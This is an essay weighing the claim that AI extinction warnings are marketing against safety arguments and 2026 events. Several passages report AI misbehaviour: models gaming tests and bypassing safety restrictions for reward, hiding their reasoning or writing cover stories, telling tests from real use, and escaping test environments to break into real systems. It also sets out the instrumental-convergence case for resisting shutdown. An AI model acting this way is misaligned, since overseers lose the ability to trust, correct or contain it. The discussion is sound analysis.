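Torres thinks the prophets are sincere. In Midlane's interview, Torres says that capitalism explains much of what technology companies do, but that utopian ideologies are the other half of the explanation and were almost the only reason the AI companies came into existence. Torres has some authority on this as a former believer who worked as a research assistant for Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicted that humans would merge with machines. Nearly everyone Torres knew in that community wore tags with instructions to freeze their bodies after death, and Altman has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains so that others can digitise them. They would have little reason to make these arrangements if they were only selling the idea of immortality.

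This is evidence that they believe in a technological afterlife, which is not quite the same as fearing extinction, but it does make pure salesmanship less likely. Torres explains how belief and interest can coincide without anyone lying. On this account, longtermism appeals to billionaires because it implies that their own projects matter more than the poor. Prévost would do better to adopt this explanation than to suggest that the prophets are playing a part, since he could then accept all the evidence for their sincerity and still object to their power.

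Bender's terms "con" and "parlor trick" are closer to the language of Lux's presentations. But she also summarises the TESCREAL paper with approval a few pages after calling AI a con. Both descriptions can fit a company whose founder believes in AGI while its sales staff exaggerate what the current product does, but they are harder to combine as explanations of one person's warning.

Torres is further from Prévost on extinction itself. In Midlane's interview, Torres describes the fear that a superintelligence might destroy humanity as part of singularitarian doctrine, and neither endorses nor rejects it. Torres was plainer about technology in general in an earlier article, quoted by Brennan, calling it "far more likely to cause our extinction" than to save humanity from the death of the Sun. Brennan also reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan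 asks how anyone would enforce it without the threat of force, which Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for accepting. Torres could support a moratorium because of present harms alone, but a person who expects technology to cause a global catastrophe cannot treat every warning of one as advertising. Torres's views therefore lend little support to Prévost's premise that AI is incapable of causing one.

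Three European scholars use Prévost's central image in an academic paper. In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) compare public statements by Altman, Musk, Hinton, Yudkowsky and Harari with those of the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, who spoke in times of crisis, threatened destruction and offered a way out. Harari's warning that AI could leave the universe in "utter darkness" reminds them of Jeremiah, who looked to the heavens and saw no light. They argue that the speakers draw on a shared cultural pattern, mostly without knowing it. Their position lies between Torres's and the marketing argument because, in their view, the speakers gain authority from the role of prophet whether or not they mean to.

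Comparing these speakers to prophets tells us something about their tone, but the comparison fits too easily. Harari denies being a prophet, and Lagerkvist and colleagues answer that the prophet Amos denied it too. They count Altman's "we'll see in the coming years" as prophetic speech because of who is speaking, though they concede that the phrase is commonplace. It is hard to think of a forecast by a famous person that would fail this test. They also chose statements that showed the pattern well, so their examples cannot show how common it is.

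Lagerkvist and colleagues touch on the commercial argument when they write that apocalyptic stories "seem to attract more rather than less investment". They cite executives who gave warnings and kept investing, and Musk's joke that Tesla had "the finest in Apocalypse technology" when it delivered its first armoured pickup trucks. Neither example separates the effect of the warnings from that of the products, and investors had plenty of reason to be interested in ChatGPT without the warnings. Lagerkvist and colleagues are more careful than Prévost about whether the predictions are true. One biblical test of a false prophet is whether the prediction fails, and they leave the prophets of AI to be judged by it.

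### What language models can do now

Of the three claims, the one about overselling has aged worst. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

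The same month, the independent evaluator METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR found that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. These are mostly software tasks with answers that a tester can check, so they are a poor guide to how well a model would run a school.

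These results refute the idea that the systems are only a sales pitch. Bender suggests that people who test language models read "reasoning" into strings of likely next words. That was a fair worry about conversations and about tests that a model could pass by exploiting superficial cues. It doesn't apply to a Lean proof, because a program checks the proof and the result doesn't depend on how a person interprets the text. She also can no longer say that everything under the label is a separate, purpose-built system, since the model behind this proof also writes software and holds conversations.

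The argument from form alone is also harder to defend than it was in 2021. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. A defender can point out that companies now reward models for correct answers as well as training them on text, so these are not quite the systems that Bender, Gebru and colleagues described. This defence saves the argument but limits it to models that few people now use.

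In *La Parole aux machines* (2025), Thibaut Giraud, a French philosopher known on YouTube as Monsieur Phi, criticises hasty dismissals of language models, particularly by the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven and the engineer Luc Julia. According to "Robots parleurs" ("Talking Robots"), Anselin's review of the book in La Vie des idées in May 2026, Giraud thinks the parrot metaphor misses the way models build internal representations of what they process. His example is a model trained only on written records of chess games. Researchers found artificial neurons in the model whose activity varied with whether a piece stood on a particular square. When they changed that activity, the model's next moves changed as though the piece had gone.

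*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports further evidence from tasks that resemble invented languages. This evidence counts against a strong version of the parrot thesis, which holds that surface patterns and word statistics ultimately explain everything a model does. The paper also notes that people now apply the phrase "stochastic parrots" to models very different from those in the paper that introduced it.

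Bender can still rely on a narrower meaning of "understand", since she holds that using language involves an intention to communicate, and a correct proof does not show that Claude intended anything. Anselin has a similar reservation about Giraud, who calls models simulators without intentions of their own yet credits them with some autonomy in their values. Anselin prefers to call them complex statistical systems that give unpredictable results when conditions change, but he adds that the practical effects, including the danger, may be much the same.

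That concession matters for Prévost because a stochastic parrot that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might also be able to break into a bank. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that a chatbot makes mistakes, since this treats software as a person. But misalignment can be described within their rule, as software that reliably steers towards a result nobody intended. So the claim about meaning, even if it is true, does not support the premise that AI cannot cause a catastrophe. The proof does not show that AI can cause one either, because proving a theorem with a mathematician's guidance is far from escaping human control.

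Criticism of ownership, labour and surveillance still holds despite all this, and in places becomes more urgent. An employee of the company that owns Claude produced the proof, which is unlikely to reassure anyone worried about who controls such systems. Bender describes translators who lost work and then received offers to correct machine translations for less money. She mentions Mercor, which supplies AI laboratories with doctors, lawyers and other experts as gig workers and was valued at $10 billion in 2025. She also cites a survey of computer-vision papers and patents in which 88% involved data about people. A system that works is more useful to police who want to identify demonstrators. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) likewise accepts the parrot thesis in full, then discusses whose views the models reproduce and whose they suppress.

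Some critics on Prévost's own side warn against relying on the charge of hype. In *Deflating “Hype” Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer list "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the responses they find "dangerously inadequate" at a time when, they write, people are losing their visas and jobs because of AI tools. Régnauld makes a similar point about critics who expect AI to be a passing fad. Prévost could take their advice without losing much, since his case against the concentration of power does not depend on AI being a sham.

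## How AI safety researchers answer the charge

Whether a speaker believes a warning, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether it is true are three separate questions. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Bible in about 1818 that Christ would return around 1843. He believed this for more than a decade before he began to preach it, so he can hardly have adopted it for the following it later brought him, but he was wrong. In 1986 the chemical company DuPont, a leading maker of CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, came out in favour of international limits on them. It stood to profit from selling the substitutes, but CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer.

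Prévost could therefore be right about the prophets' profits and wrong about the danger, and AI safety researchers could be sincere and mistaken.

### Warnings from before and outside the industry

The fear of uncontrollable machines is older than the companies that now profit from AI. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the problem now called misalignment in *Science* in 1960, warning that anyone who sets a machine to work and can't interrupt it had better be sure of having given it the right purpose. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last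 invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Nobody in a marketing department invented this idea, then, although companies may have found it useful later.

Many who repeat the warning today work outside the companies. In October 2026 Bengio advised people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner, then changed his mind. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international halt to the work the companies depend on.

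Prévost's side has a good reply about Yudkowsky, whom Altman credited in 2023 with doing more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and with being crucial to the decision to start OpenAI. A sincere warning can evidently attract founders and money to the technology it warns against. But that still doesn't show that the story comes from the people who profit from it.

### A resignation in September 2026

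On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported his charge that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood them but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed any rival would be less careful.

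Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

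Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that sceptics read the companies' own warnings as promotion. Coxon said his fears were not a "marketing stunt", but his denial proves little, since anyone performing a stunt would say the same. The timing is more informative, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Claims that AI would soon "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight" may have appealed to some investors. They would have been less pleased that Senator Bernie Sanders took up Coxon's concerns the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development.

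The marketing reading therefore explains Coxon's decision badly, but it explains the company's response better. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account, the posts had drawn 169 million views within five days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. If a company can accept an accusation of gambling with everyone's lives and carry on, Prévost has some reason to suspect, as he did in his September column, that such warnings do the industry little harm. It is unknown whether this one helped Anthropic.

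What employees say privately is also evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios that November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If the danger were only a sales message, employees should be calmer in private than their employers are in public, but these employees were more alarmed.

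Anonymous sources can't establish how common the fear is, and the claim that a model is "too dangerous to release" has a poor record. OpenAI said something similar about GPT-2 in February 2019, then released the full model nine months later, and no disaster followed. Still, if the fear were a sham, a very large number of people would by now have to be taking part in it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

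### What the companies gain

Prévost's charge is stronger against the companies themselves. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

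Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes how hard even that power would have been to use. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The bill would have required the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Evaluators could have certified themselves. The bill would also have overridden state laws on advanced AI and denied the department any power to set standards for what counts as a safe model.

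This came from a company whose chief executive, Amodei, had spent the year calling for tougher rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he likened advanced models to aeroplanes, which must pass tests before they carry passengers.

 

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill, saying that it translated existing proposals and left out some of what Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would settle for. Cimino also said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

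AgoraVox's *Intelligence Artificielle* (2026), an opinion piece on a French citizen-journalism site, notes that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to suspend development if it could not control the risks. The company argued that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful rivals. By late November it had gone public. Amodei's warnings also set his company apart from those rivals. In an essay that January, he called some of the doom talk of 2023 and 2024 "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but added that the real danger was now much closer (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Quartz read the essay as partly a "positioning statement".

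But AI safety advocates were the leaked bill's fiercest critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said it made him "viscerally angry". Hashim compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought even the draft that became that bill did too little about advanced AI. Anthropic and its critics use much the same language about catastrophe but want different laws. Prévost's single category of "prophets" hides this conflict, which would help his case, since the safety advocates had caught a company doing what he accuses the whole group of doing.

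### The technical argument

The case for catastrophic risk doesn't depend on anyone's character. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, but their training methods don't let them determine what such a system will aim at. Almost any aim gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being stopped. A system capable enough to act on those reasons could therefore permanently take control away from people.

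Critics of the argument's first step doubt that the companies will succeed. One respondent to a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" The recent results in mathematics and software make that confidence harder to share, though they don't prove it wrong. The argument may hold even without AGI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), published two years before ChatGPT's release, argued that AI could threaten humanity without reaching human level in every domain. For example, a system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers might do enormous damage.

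The claim about training is easiest to see in programming. A developer gives a model a task and a set of automatic tests, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts its internal numbers so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. The adjustment strengthens whatever passed the tests, whether that was good programming or a trick that fooled them. Mills reports that more capable systems get better at such tricks, including bypassing safety restrictions when this earns a higher score. Developers used to catch some of this by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a cover story.

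However, training seems to work fairly well. Executives at both companies say that more powerful models follow their users' intentions better most of the time, and a comparison with the chatbots of 2022 makes that plausible. They also accept that a powerful model's rare failures can do more harm. Marks says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Much of the disagreement is about whether nudging will be enough for systems that people can no longer check, which nobody has yet been able to test.

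Researchers call the step about resources *instrumental convergence*: different final aims lead to the same intermediate ones. A system told to run a factory, cure a disease or win at chess will do better with more computing power, and will fail if someone switches it off halfway. It therefore has reason to seek computing power and avoid being switched off, even without a fear of death or love of power. Critics answer that this describes a planner with one long-term goal, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Developers can also train systems to accept correction. In 2022, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised the more philosophical objection that the argument assumes a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity but unable to reconsider its goal.

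That objection is not decisive, because people do reconsider their goals and keep them. The reply about chatbots was stronger when chatbots were the main product. Companies now sell agents that work for long periods with little supervision, because customers want to delegate long tasks. Those agents are more like the planner in the argument.

Even an AI system with bad aims and a reason to resist would still have to overcome human efforts to stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the objection that people would have many opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe. I can think of no stronger objection to the overall case for existential risk from AI.

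 It weakens if systems learn to recognise tests and behave well during them, since people might then see no reason to intervene.

Nobody can turn this argument into a reliable probability. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of advanced systems. These figures, like Hubinger's, are opinions, but their weakness as evidence does not support Prévost's premise that AI *cannot* cause a catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. This principle justifies looking into the risk, but it does not determine how much to spend on it,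 and nobody could apply it to every imaginable disaster.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards.

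Anthropic examined four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

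The incidents support the claim that training does not reliably give a system the aims its makers intended. They are much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. The models were carrying out an assigned task in the wrong place, partly through human error, and Anthropic's account does not describe them trying to preserve themselves or gain power. Anthropic was also judging its own products and had an obvious interest in finding carelessness rather than deceit.

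The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and published in February before these incidents, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Hubinger likewise considered the risk from current models low when he endorsed Coxon's warning. To get from the summer's break-ins to extinction, a system would have to keep a harmful aim over time, hide it, survive attempts to shut it down and overcome everyone who opposed it. Nothing in the four cases comes near that. But because AI systems broke into other companies' computers, it is difficult to describe AI as merely a screen for ideology.

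### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated various risks, including bias, misinformation and job losses.

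The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose slightly in the first study. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The effect did not appear in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction.

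*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and calls the distraction claim untrue. The experiments can't show that, because they measured what members of the public said after reading a few headlines, whereas Prévost and Bender also worry about institutions. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

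The evidence on legislators is thin. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee concluded that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

French-speaking safety campaigners do not accept that people must choose between addressing AI's present harms and its future dangers. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a Paris nonprofit, helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which asked governments to agree on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. The appeal lists disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human-rights violations alongside engineered pandemics and the prospect of AI far surpassing people. However, a petition takes little effort, and its wording does not show which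 of these risks campaigners spend most of their time on.

In his AgoraVox piece on Coxon's resignation, Christophe Cros Houplon combines the two concerns in a way closer to Prévost's politics. He takes the researchers' fear as genuine and is angry at the companies, which he accuses of playing Russian roulette with humanity while watching the stock market. He shares Prévost's hostility to the owners of AI, but his comes from believing the warning that Prévost rejects.
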